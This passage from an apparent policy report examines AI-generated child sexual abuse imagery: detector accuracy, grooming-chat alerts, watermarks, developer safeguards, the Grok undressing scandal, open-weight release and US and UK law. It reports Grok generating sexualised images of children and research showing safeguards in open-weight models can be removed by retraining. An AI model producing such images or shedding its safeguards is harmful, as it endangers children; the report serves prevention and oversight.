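Such tests are becoming more important in Britain, where Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommends this kind of detection for certain services. Ofcom can also require particular detection tools once the government has approved minimum accuracy standards. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favours accrediting tools through audits and has rejected mandatory independent testing. An audit can find poor procedures, but a test on images the vendor has never held is much better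 evidence of accuracy. The Polish project shows that a hotline can host such a test without handing over any images.

### Telling AI images from photographs

Software that detects AI images usually looks for faint statistical traces left by image generators. It can be almost perfect on images like those it was trained on but close to useless on others.

*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that a detector called PGC correctly classified 99.62 per cent of images in a standard test. But when Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried PGC on images that had circulated online, in *WildAIGC-Bench*, it did no better than chance.

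Their test contains 600 pictures made or edited with AI, many of which people had shared as photographs of real events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for how each AI picture was made. The table gives the average results for three kinds of detector and the best single model's results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs correctly accepted as genuine, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

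| Detector | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly called AI | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten purpose-built image detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Six language models specialised in detecting fakes | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| Eight general-purpose language models that accept images | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the general-purpose models | 60% | 2% | 79% |

Five of the ten image detectors date from 2025, and the best of those reached 67 per cent. A stricter cut-off would not solve the problem, because the detectors were also worse than in earlier tests at ranking AI images above photographs. A simple majority vote among detectors would not solve it either, because 37 per cent of the AI images were classified as real by at least three-quarters of the detectors.

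The general-purpose models did best, but some of their advantage may not carry over to abuse imagery. One of them correctly identified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake, partly by using the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. Models have no such facts about an unknown child or the bedroom in the picture.

Researchers are trying to make detectors work on images from unfamiliar generators. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) argues that training sets cover too little of what generators can produce, and that adding more images of the same kind won't fix this. Its method finds images that a detector classifies with low confidence and adds them to the training data. On average it beat a recent leading method by 4.6 per cent, a useful gain but small compared with the gaps in the table.

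*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* reports much larger progress. Most existing detectors in its comparison correctly classified only 46 to 75 per cent of images collected from real online use, while its own method scored 95 to 98 per cent. The method also scored 96 and almost 100 per cent on two sets of images from generators absent from its training data. Similarly impressive results have failed to hold up before. Yu and colleagues' own detector averaged 95 per cent on eight other test sets but fell to 61 per cent on their test set. They did not test the new method.

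None of these studies tested detectors on CSAM, so we don't know whether detectors would do better or worse on it. A hotline would have to run that test, as one did in Poland.

### A missed child or a pointless search

A detector that mistakes an AI image for a photograph can cause a pointless search, while the opposite mistake can leave a child in danger.

Suppose police have 1,000 pictures of unidentified children, of which 900 are photographs and 100 are wholly synthetic. At the average error rates of the ten image detectors, the software would label 28 of the synthetic pictures and 104 of the photographs as AI. If police set aside every picture with that label, they would avoid 28 searches for children who do not exist, but they would also abandon 104 pictures of real children. With the best model in the table, they would avoid 60 such searches and abandon 14 pictures of real children.

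Even the second result is far too poor to justify closing a case. A detector might help investigators decide which pictures to examine first, but it would still move pictures of some real children down the queue. It would be safer to use the detector's result only alongside other evidence, such as whether the same room appears in older recordings.

An image correctly identified as AI-generated may still show a real child who needs to be found, because some AI images are altered photos of real children.

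### Watermarks and signed records

A generator can also mark its own images so that they can be identified as synthetic. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the image that people can't see but the developer's software can detect. Signed provenance data is a record, attached to the file, of how the image was made. The developer signs it cryptographically so that anyone can check who issued the record and whether it has changed since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a widely used standard for these records.

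Amazon's own image models put an invisible watermark in every picture and attach a signed provenance record by default. The company also offers a tool that checks for the watermark. Amazon says provenance data can help police separate generated images from pictures of child victims.

A valid mark is strong evidence that AI played a part, but investigators can infer very little from a missing one, because many generators add no mark and a mark may be lost before the picture reaches them. Some marks do survive. Yu and colleagues include a picture from an online post in which a fact-checking organisation had found an invisible watermark. Amazon gives no figures on how often its marks survive.

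The bigger obstacle is that offenders prefer open-weight models, and no company can ensure that images from these carry a mark. The companies most willing to add marks are also likely to have other safeguards. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM, so its watermark may rarely appear on the images police need to sort.

Marks are still more useful than their limited coverage suggests. If 20 per cent of AI CSAM came from generators that add a mark, and 70 per cent of those marks survived, police could recognise 14 per cent of the material as AI. That is only half of what the average image detector caught in the test by Yu and colleagues, but police would hardly ever mislabel an ordinary photograph, whereas the detectors did so 12 per cent of the time. For child protection, having so few false positives would be well worth the lower detection rate.

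### Finished chats and early warnings

Grooming is harder to label than an image, because a single message may be harmless while the whole conversation is not. Early research mostly classified chats after they had ended, which can help build a prosecution. To protect a child, software has to follow the conversation as it happens and decide after every message whether to raise an alert, and an earlier alert is based on less evidence.

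Most studies use the same few datasets. PAN12, from a 2012 research competition, supplies ordinary chats, including sexual conversations between consenting adults that are easy to confuse with grooming. ChatCoder2 supplies grooming chats, which American volunteers recorded while posing as children. PANC combines the two and is meant for testing early warnings. The volunteers' replies may differ from a real child's, and the conversations are well over a decade old.

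An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, used PANC to train a detector on when to raise an alert. Earlier systems were trained only on labels for whole chats, so they often flagged harmless small talk. An and colleagues labelled individual messages instead. They rewarded the detector for raising an alert on a risky message, with a larger reward for an earlier alert, and penalised it for flagging a harmless message or letting a grooming chat end without an alert.

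They tested it on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones. The published rates imply that it flagged 68 of the grooming chats and 56 of the normal ones, a precision of 55 per cent. But in nine of the 68 grooming chats, the message that triggered the alert was not yet risky. If those alerts count as mistakes, precision falls to 47.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for the best earlier system.

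On average, the alert came within the first fifth of the conversation. The grooming chats averaged about 2,050 messages, so a fifth is still roughly 400 messages.

### From test chats to a real platform

As with hash matching, precision depends on how common the target is. When An and colleagues ran the test with only ten normal chats for every grooming chat, precision rose from 47.5 to 82 per cent.

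On a real platform the change goes the other way. Suppose that one chat in 10,000 involves grooming. In the full test, the detector flagged 98.6 per cent of grooming chats and 0.48 per cent of normal ones. The precision formula used for hash matching then gives:

precision = 0.986 × 0.0001 / (0.986 × 0.0001 + 0.0048 × 0.9999) ≈ 2%

In a million chats, the platform would get about 99 correct alerts and 4,800 false ones. Moderators might be able to review that many, but they would be reading the private conversations of thousands of innocent people.

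Even this may be optimistic, because the normal chats in the test averaged only 36 messages. They were this short partly because the makers of the dataset had cut conversations into segments. Friends and relatives easily exchange 2,000 messages. The detector raised about one false alert per 7,500 normal messages. If that rate stayed constant, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of normal conversations as long as the average grooming chat.

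Yubo's results look far better. According to the European Commission, the company reports that moderators confirmed 87 per cent of the conversations its software flagged as grooming. At that rate, the 3,742 grooming cases it identified in 2024 came with only about 560 false flags. Grooming may be more common on an app where young people meet strangers, which would raise precision. Yubo may also have set its software to flag only the clearest cases, which would also raise precision but miss more children, and it does not say how many it missed.

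Yubo calls the 87 per cent its "accuracy", but it is precision, the share of alerts that were correct. The Commission also cites research in which detectors reached 92 per cent accuracy, meaning the share of all chats that they classified correctly, so the two figures are not comparable. Accuracy can be high even if a detector finds no grooming. In the test by An and colleagues, a program that never raised an alert would have been 99.4 per cent accurate.

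Other companies publish even less. Thorn says that in 2025 its text classifier flagged 1.3 million of 318.5 million lines as possible child exploitation, a category that includes sextortion as well as grooming. Thorn does not say how many flags moderators confirmed, and one conversation can contain many flagged lines.

Better models will not remove every mistake. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* points out that automated moderation can use only what is on the platform, while facts elsewhere can decide whether someone is guilty. The platform's data may not show, for example, that the adult arranging to meet a child is her aunt. An alert therefore justifies review by a trained person, but it is a poor reason to suspend or report anyone automatically.

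Ofcom proposed in 2025 that services should use technology to detect grooming, but did not include this in the decisions it announced in November 2026. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology for a broader range of harms. For now it is strengthening measures that stop strangers from contacting children. This is a sensible priority while the error rates of grooming detection are so uncertain, though these measures will not protect a child from someone they already know. Some companies are going further voluntarily. Meta has told Ofcom that it will introduce AI tools to detect sexualised conversations with children.

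### Messages written by a language model

The grooming chats in PAN12 and ChatCoder2 predate modern chatbots, and An and colleagues did not test machine-written messages, so their results cannot show whether detectors work as well when an offender uses a language model.

Offenders' use of AI to write messages could have little effect on grooming detection, since their aims stay the same and a detector may have learned to recognise them, or a large effect, since the wording may be unlike anything in the training data. Software that detects machine-written text could not show whether a message is grooming, because many people now use AI to write or translate innocent messages.

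Police could test whether existing detectors catch fewer grooming chats when the suspect used a language model, without creating any new grooming text. They could run the detectors on chats from closed cases in which a seized device shows such use, then compare the share caught with the share caught in other grooming cases. A few dozen cases would be enough to reveal a large difference.

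## What model developers do and where it fails

Hotlines and platforms can deal with an image only after someone has made it. The developer of a generative model can act earlier, by choosing what the model learns from, training it to refuse and filtering users' requests. How well these measures work depends heavily on whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

### Cleaning the training data

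Concern about abuse images in training data goes back largely to one study. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) examined LAION-5B, a public index of captioned web images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found at least 1,008 cases of CSAM, according to The Decoder. Thiel applied hash matching to only part of the dataset, so the whole probably held thousands more, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) points out.

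The index had about 5.8 billion entries, or 5.8 million for each confirmed abuse image. Fortune (2023) reported that LAION, the non-profit that compiled it, took its datasets offline. LAION later published a cleaned version. Neither step changed the models already trained on the original. Removing what a trained model has learned from a picture is very hard, and the surest remedy is to train a new model. Thiel therefore also called for an end to the distribution of certain generators trained on the data.

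Some developers, including Amazon, now scan their data for CSAM before training. Companies have continued to find CSAM in training data since the LAION-5B case, and NCMEC counted more than 12,000 such reports in 2025. Hash matching misses images that are not on a list of known material, so a thorough developer would also run a classifier.

### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Even if developers deleted every abuse image from the training data, a generator could still combine adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford researchers thought this was probably happening already, according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset*. A more thorough proposal is to keep pictures of children and sexual content out of the same training set.

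Either choice makes the product worse. A generator trained without images of children can't illustrate a school textbook. One trained without nudity will probably be worse at anatomy and classical painting, and will be of no use to makers of lawful adult material. For a general-purpose product, the second loss is usually easier to accept.

Separation also depends on how well the filter works. If a dataset of 5 billion images includes 100 million sexual ones and the filter removes 99 per cent of those, a million remain, and the developer has to test whether the model still learns from them. According to The Decoder, changes to the training data were supposed to make a later version of one widely used generator safer than its predecessor. Anyone who had already downloaded the earlier version could keep using it.

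### Refusals and tests before release

Developers train language models to decline certain requests. They give the model many examples of requests with the answers they want, and adjust its weights to make such answers more likely. This makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. The wide gaps between models in the CAREBench test suggest that some developers could do much better with existing methods.

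Before release, companies also do "red teaming", in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Meta (2024) says it does this with experts on child exploitation and fixes the weaknesses they find. Such tests are harder to run for CSAM than for most other harms, because many countries' laws restrict what a tester may generate. A company can safely count how often its model refuses, but that count doesn't show what the model would produce when it doesn't refuse.

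### Filters, bans and reports

On a hosted service, the company can also add filters around the model. One checks the request and any uploaded picture, and another checks the result before the user sees it. If each filter missed 5 per cent of abusive attempts and their mistakes were independent, 0.25 per cent of attempts would get past both, or 2,500 in a million. In practice the two filters may well share weaknesses, particularly if the same company trained both on similar examples.

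When a filter catches someone, the company can close the account, which protects only that service. It can also report the user to NCMEC, and that report may lead police to a child.

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of reports it has made. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and those for the two earlier years come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

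| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold but the content in them rose only 23-fold, because the average report went from more than three items to one. The rise in reports therefore exaggerates even the increase in what OpenAI found. OpenAI also says that it may send several reports about the same user or item, and that the total includes reports that supplement earlier ones.

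The 69 per cent rise in reports from 2025 to 2026 is harder to dismiss, since content rose by the same proportion. It still has at least three possible causes. More people may have used OpenAI's products, a larger share of them may have attempted abuse, or the company may have caught a larger share of the attempts. These effects multiply, so a 19 per cent increase in each would have raised reports by 69 per cent. New functions can also add reports. The 2025 figures exclude OpenAI's video generator Sora, which came out that September, and any reports about it in early 2026 would add to the later total.

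The figures also include uploads, so they are not a count of images that OpenAI's models generated.

OpenAI could separate the causes of the rise fairly easily by running its unchanged 2025 filters on a random sample of 2026 traffic and publishing the number of detections per million users. If that rate stayed level, the rise would have come from growth in users and better detection. Publishing the rate would be an easy first step towards better reporting by providers, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) lists among OpenAI's aims for American policy.

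Comparisons between companies are even less informative. According to Briefly, Google publishes the number of its reports to NCMEC but not the share related to AI. A developer with few reports may have few offenders among its users, or it may be bad at finding them.

### Withdrawing a model

If a hosted model is found to produce CSAM, its provider can disable that function for all users at once. The developer of a downloadable model can stop offering the file and ask hosting sites to remove it, but existing copies will keep working.

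Hosting sites have a further problem because users modify open-weight models and publish the variants. The IWF has found variants made to depict known abuse victims. Thorn worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on a safety protocol, released in December 2025, that covers hosting services as well as developers (Thorn, 2025). Removing a variant is more likely to stop a casual user than a determined offender, who may still have a copy or find one elsewhere.

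### What companies promised in 2024

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with responsible technology, launched principles for preventing the use of generative AI in child sexual abuse. Signatories promised to consider child safety when developing, releasing and maintaining their models. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the first ten signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July 2024.

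The commitments are voluntary and leave companies much discretion. Meta, for example, announced that it would apply the principles "as appropriate". The organisers recommended that every company report on its progress every three months. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed, and the others chose to report once a year. The companies with the most users are among those that report once a year.

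Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* covers the first year, to April 2025, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) says the report contains "real wins". Because the companies submit the information themselves, such reports are better evidence that a company has adopted a safeguard than that the safeguard works. Their main value may be that companies will find it awkward to admit they haven't cleaned their data after publicly promising to do so.

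When Thorn (2025) listed the eleven signatories that March, xAI was not among them.

### How Grok came to undress children

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and a sister company of the social network X. Its chatbot, Grok, was at the centre of the largest known failure of a hosted service to prevent sexual images of real people, including children. The fullest public account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

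Grok began generating images in August 2024. In spring 2025 xAI let people on X ask the @Grok account to make or edit a picture inside a conversation, and in July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December 2025 it added an edit button to images on X, including those posted by other people, so a user could alter a stranger's photo with very little effort. Anyone who could see a public conversation could also see anything @Grok made in it.

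Users soon had Grok undress large numbers of people in images, mostly women but also children. X and xAI say they became aware of the problem on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls.

xAI already had filters on requests and outputs, and it used lists of known CSAM hashes. Its privacy assessment had considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation but rated the risk of periodic sexual deepfakes as low. The Canadian investigators found that it had not considered what would happen if many people tried at once. X did not extend its own assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after the model's introduction.

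*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and that one called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Three estimates of the output

The best-known estimates of Grok's sexualised images come from a newspaper and two non-profits. The New York Times (2026) looked for sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also counted images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's sample counts. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) measured a broader category, images of people in "minimal attire".

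| Source | Period | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days | About 4.4 million posts | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41%) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sample of 20,000, scaled up to about 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images, 23,338 of them of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 images, no scaling | 53% with people in minimal attire; 2% with people who looked 18 or younger |

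The CCDH's figure of roughly 23,000 sexualised images of children is scaled up from 101 in a sample of 20,000. If the sample was random and the images were correctly classified, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Correct classification is the more important condition. If a young adult had been mistaken for a child in just one of every 200 other sexualised images, that would account for about 64 of the 101. Older teenagers who look like adults may equally have been missed.

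The CCDH did not check the original photos or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its figure does not show how many real children were involved. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images as CSAM, which goes beyond the estimate because "sexualised" is broader than any legal definition and no hotline had assessed the images individually.

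The 2 per cent from AI Forensics does not conflict with the CCDH's half a per cent, because AI Forensics counted every image of a young-looking person, including innocent ones, and used a Google model to estimate ages.

Even allowing for large errors, Grok probably produced thousands of sexualised pictures of children in 11 days. For comparison, the IWF confirmed 8,029 AI images and videos as criminal in all of 2025. The CCDH's 11-day period began the day after X and xAI say they learned of the problem, so by their own account they knew about it when Grok made these images.

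### What xAI changed

On 8 January 2026 xAI blocked the @Grok account from producing sexualised images of identifiable people and limited its image function to paying users. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. The Canadian investigators considered this far too slow because more than ten days had passed since the companies started their crisis procedure. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on X on 15 January.

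The changes had some effect. X told the Canadian investigators that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half, but did not give the starting number. AI Forensics provides better evidence because it is independent of X. It found that by 13 and 14 January, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from more than half to nearly 10 per cent. This measure includes lawful pictures and does not show what happened to images of children.

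xAI later added measures to reject requests to remove clothing and to recognise pictures of minors, and cut back image generation for people who don't pay. Charging for a function reduces the number of images and makes users easier to trace, but a paying user can do just as much harm to a child.

The investigators also asked how many harmful images of adults and children Grok had generated. xAI replied that it had no reliable way to break this down for its separate app and website. Without such counts, a company cannot show that it has reduced the number of harmful images its model generates.

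### What regulators have decided

In court and before regulators, X and xAI have argued that they had safeguards. They also told the Canadian investigators that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Such a user deserves blame, but that does not excuse the company that offered the function. The two authorities that have reached findings both held the companies responsible as well.

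The Amsterdam District Court did so first, on 26 March 2026. Offlimits, a Dutch centre for online abuse, produced screenshots showing that Grok could still sexualise a photo of a real person after xAI had added safeguards. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies failed to show that their measures worked. The court banned them from generating undressed images of Dutch residents without explicit consent and from making or distributing CSAM in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok for as long as people could misuse it in this way. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

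Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar conclusion on 11 June, finding that the companies had broken privacy law and that, although they now had several layers of safeguards, they had not shown that these worked. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they had. The companies refused to suspend it but agreed to other measures, including yearly independent audits. The commissioner could not compel them, and the commissioner's office has used the case to ask for powers to issue orders and fines.

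The two investigations that could lead to the largest fines remain undecided. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced one on 26 January, and Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome on 3 December. Ofcom opened the other on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties concerning illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom cannot pursue xAI itself. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that British law limits Ofcom's ability to investigate images created by standalone chatbots.

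The Dutch and Canadian decisions rightly put the burden of proof on the company, because only the company can measure its filters on all its traffic. Outsiders can do little more than show that the filters failed on a particular day.

### After a model has been downloaded

However badly xAI handled the case, it could quickly change Grok for every user. Nobody can do that with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Users can also turn off any filter supplied with the model, because it runs on their own computers. This is the main limit on what developers can do, because the offenders who make AI CSAM prefer models they can run themselves.

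Open release cannot be undone, and this, together with that preference, is the strongest reason to restrict it. A company that later finds abuse images in its data, or a weakness its testers missed, can correct a hosted model but not copies that people have already downloaded. Thiel told Fortune that the field had "effectively rushed to market", and DailyAI quotes Thiel as saying that a dataset scraped from the entire web should not have been open-sourced without much more rigorous attention.

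Opponents of restriction can reply that capable models are already in circulation, so a ban would burden honest developers and leave offenders with what they have. This is largely true of still images but less convincing for new abilities such as video. The IWF's count of AI videos jumped in the same year that several open-weight video models came out. The timing doesn't prove that those models caused the increase, but it suggests that a new release can make matters much worse even when older models are widely available.

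Open models also help to protect children. Police and hotlines can't simply send abuse images to a company's servers for analysis, so they need software that runs on their own machines, as the Polish hotline's classifiers do. Outside researchers can examine an open model's weights and sometimes its training data, whereas xAI's users and regulators had to rely on the company's own account of much of what its safeguards did. Restrictions on open models would also favour the few companies that can afford to run a large hosted service, and those companies are not always careful, as the case of Grok shows.

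If one country prohibits the release of a model, a developer in another can still publish a similar one, and people in the first country can download it. A national rule would work much better against large companies that want to do business in that country than against a small group of volunteers abroad.

Few of these objections apply to models that analyse pictures without generating them, or to most text models. A restriction confined to models that generate photorealistic images or video would therefore not affect most of the useful open models. It could also set conditions for release instead of forbidding it. For example, a developer might have to separate depictions of children from sexual content in the training data and run the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. During those months, the developer would see what people tried to do with the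 model and could still correct it.

### Safeguards inside the weights

The effect of such conditions would depend on whether any safeguard survives once users can change the model. Developers can build safeguards into the weights in three main ways. They can leave material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or try to remove an ability after the model has learned it.

Research on language models suggests that filtering the training data gives the longest-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The protection was incomplete, but the models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

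Safeguards added later have a poorer record. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined methods meant to withstand tampering and found them less durable than the original tests had suggested. It also found that such tests can easily mislead people about how strong a safeguard is. Legislators should therefore be wary when a developer cites its own tests to describe an open model as tamper-resistant.

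Neither study concerned image generators. Filtering may protect them better or worse, because knowledge of biological weapons consists of technical facts, while an image generator has to learn what things look like. Researchers could study this without any illegal material by keeping two harmless subjects out of the same training set and measuring how much retraining it takes before the model can combine them. Separating the training data is currently the most promising safeguard for an open image model, but without such a study nobody can say how much retraining it would withstand.

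## Criminal law and police investigation

Where developers' safeguards do not apply, preventing abuse depends heavily on the threat of prosecution. American, British and EU law treat selling and sharing AI CSAM in broadly similar ways. They differ on realistic abuse images of children who do not exist, when someone makes and keeps them at home, and on models built to produce such images.

### Two kinds of law in the United States

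American prosecutors can charge people over sexual images of children under obscenity law or under child pornography law, which still uses the older term for CSAM. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits the two kinds of law differently.

The Supreme Court gave states wide power over child pornography in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). It upheld the child pornography conviction of a bookseller who had sold films of young boys to an undercover officer, although the jury had acquitted him of obscenity. The Court reasoned that making such a film requires the abuse of a child, that the film harms the child again as it circulates, that sales give producers a reason to abuse more children, and that such films have very little artistic or scientific value. All but the last of these reasons depend on a real child having been filmed. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court relied on similar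 reasons to let states punish possession at home.

Obscenity law does not require a victim. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) sets out the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Even a drawing can meet this test. But under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the government cannot punish people merely for having obscene material at home.

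| | Child pornography law | Obscenity law |
|---|---|---|
| Must the image involve a real child? | Yes, under the Supreme Court's reasoning | No |
| Does serious artistic or scientific value make it lawful? | No | Yes |
| Can the government punish possession at home? | Yes | No |

In 1996, Congress extended child pornography law to images that only appeared to show a minor, so that an offence would not require a real child. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that offenders used virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged viewers to commit abuse, and that they sustained the market for real recordings. The Court replied that offenders can misuse many innocent things to lure a child, and that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech. It also thought that few producers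 would risk abusing real children if computer images were an equally good product. The evidence for this substitution argument has not improved since the ruling.

The government also warned that it might become impossible to prove that a recording showed a real child. The majority answered that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, left open whether a narrow ban might be valid if technology made prosecutions for real recordings unworkable. The government's argument about proof is much stronger today than in 2002, when realistic synthetic images were largely hypothetical.

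Congress responded in 2003 with Section 1466A, which bans obscene images of minors even if the minors do not exist. Making or distributing such an image carries five to 20 years in prison. The law also punishes possession, which put it in conflict with *Stanley*.

### The Anderegg case

In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user to NCMEC for sending apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account. Police traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home. According to Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and, under a separate law, with sending obscene material to a minor.

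In 2025 the district court dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* reports that all three judges agreed.

The court based this result on three Supreme Court cases. *Stanley* protects the private possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne* makes an exception for images of real children. *Free Speech Coalition* prevents lower courts from extending that exception to virtual children, because the Supreme Court has already rejected nearly the same arguments the government made here. The judges expressed "some concerns" about where these cases draw the lines, but said that only the Supreme Court could redraw them.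 One judge wrote separately to say that courts would benefit from new guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

The ruling is narrower than news reports of a right to possess AI CSAM suggest. The court considered only the facts of this case, in which the government had conceded that the images neither showed a real child nor could be linked to one. In another case, prosecutors might prove that a model was trained on recordings of a particular survivor and argue that its images harm that survivor. A court could reasonably treat those images differently from the ones in *Free Speech Coalition*, whose production had no victim.

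The appeal did not concern the production charge either. As things stand, a man may keep an image at home but could go to prison for at least five years for making it there. The Supreme Court has long refused to extend *Stanley* beyond possession, for example to carrying obscene material across state lines. But nearly everyone who owned an obscene film in 1969 got it from someone else. With an image generator, a person can make and keep a picture without anything entering or leaving the home. If courts allow the production charge in such cases, the right to possess the picture will protect very few people who make their own.

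The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states in the Midwest and the South, upheld a conviction under Section 1466A in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. The defendant had received obscene anime images and argued that they showed no real children. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the child is real or fictional. This ruling is compatible with the Seventh Circuit's, which decided only on possession, because Seaton's conviction for the drawings was for receiving them. The Eighth Circuit had also rejected a challenge to the possession offence in *United States v. Buie* (2019), but that challenge was to the offence as a whole, not to its use against one person for images kept at home.

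Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The Court could do so without abandoning *Stanley*, for example by allowing bans on possessing images that an ordinary viewer would take for photographs of a real child. Such bans would be based on the difficulty of telling fakes from recordings and would not cover drawings.

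### State laws

Most prosecutions in the United States are brought under state law. Enough Abuse, a campaign group, counted 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. These laws differ considerably. A law that covers only altered pictures of identifiable children raises few constitutional problems, while one that punishes possession of any realistic image raises the same problem as Section 1466A.

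Since September 2025, Texas has gone further than most states by making it a crime to possess obscene material that appears to show a child, including AI images and cartoons. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) points out that the Anderegg ruling could lead to a constitutional test of Texas law. Texas is outside the Seventh Circuit, so its courts need not follow the ruling, but they are bound by *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*.

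### The United Kingdom

An indecent image of a child can be illegal under British law even if no real child was involved. Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to pseudo-photographs in 1994, long before modern image generators. Making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five. British courts count even downloading an image as "making" it, so generating one at home clearly counts too.

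AI CSAM was already illegal, but until recently a model adapted to produce it was not, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Possessing a "paedophile manual" was also a crime, but the definition left out pseudo-photographs, so it did not cover guides to making AI CSAM.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fills both gaps and adds an offence for people who help to run abuse sites.

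| New or extended offence | What it covers | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering something made or adapted to create abuse images | 5 years |
| Manuals | Possessing advice on abusing children sexually or, now, on creating synthetic abuse images | 3 years |
| Online facilitation | Providing, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse | 10 years |

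An image generator can be a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence for building one looks low compared with the ten-year maximum for making a single picture, since one model can produce any number of pictures of a survivor. But most people who build such a model have probably also made images with it, and prosecutors can charge them with both offences.

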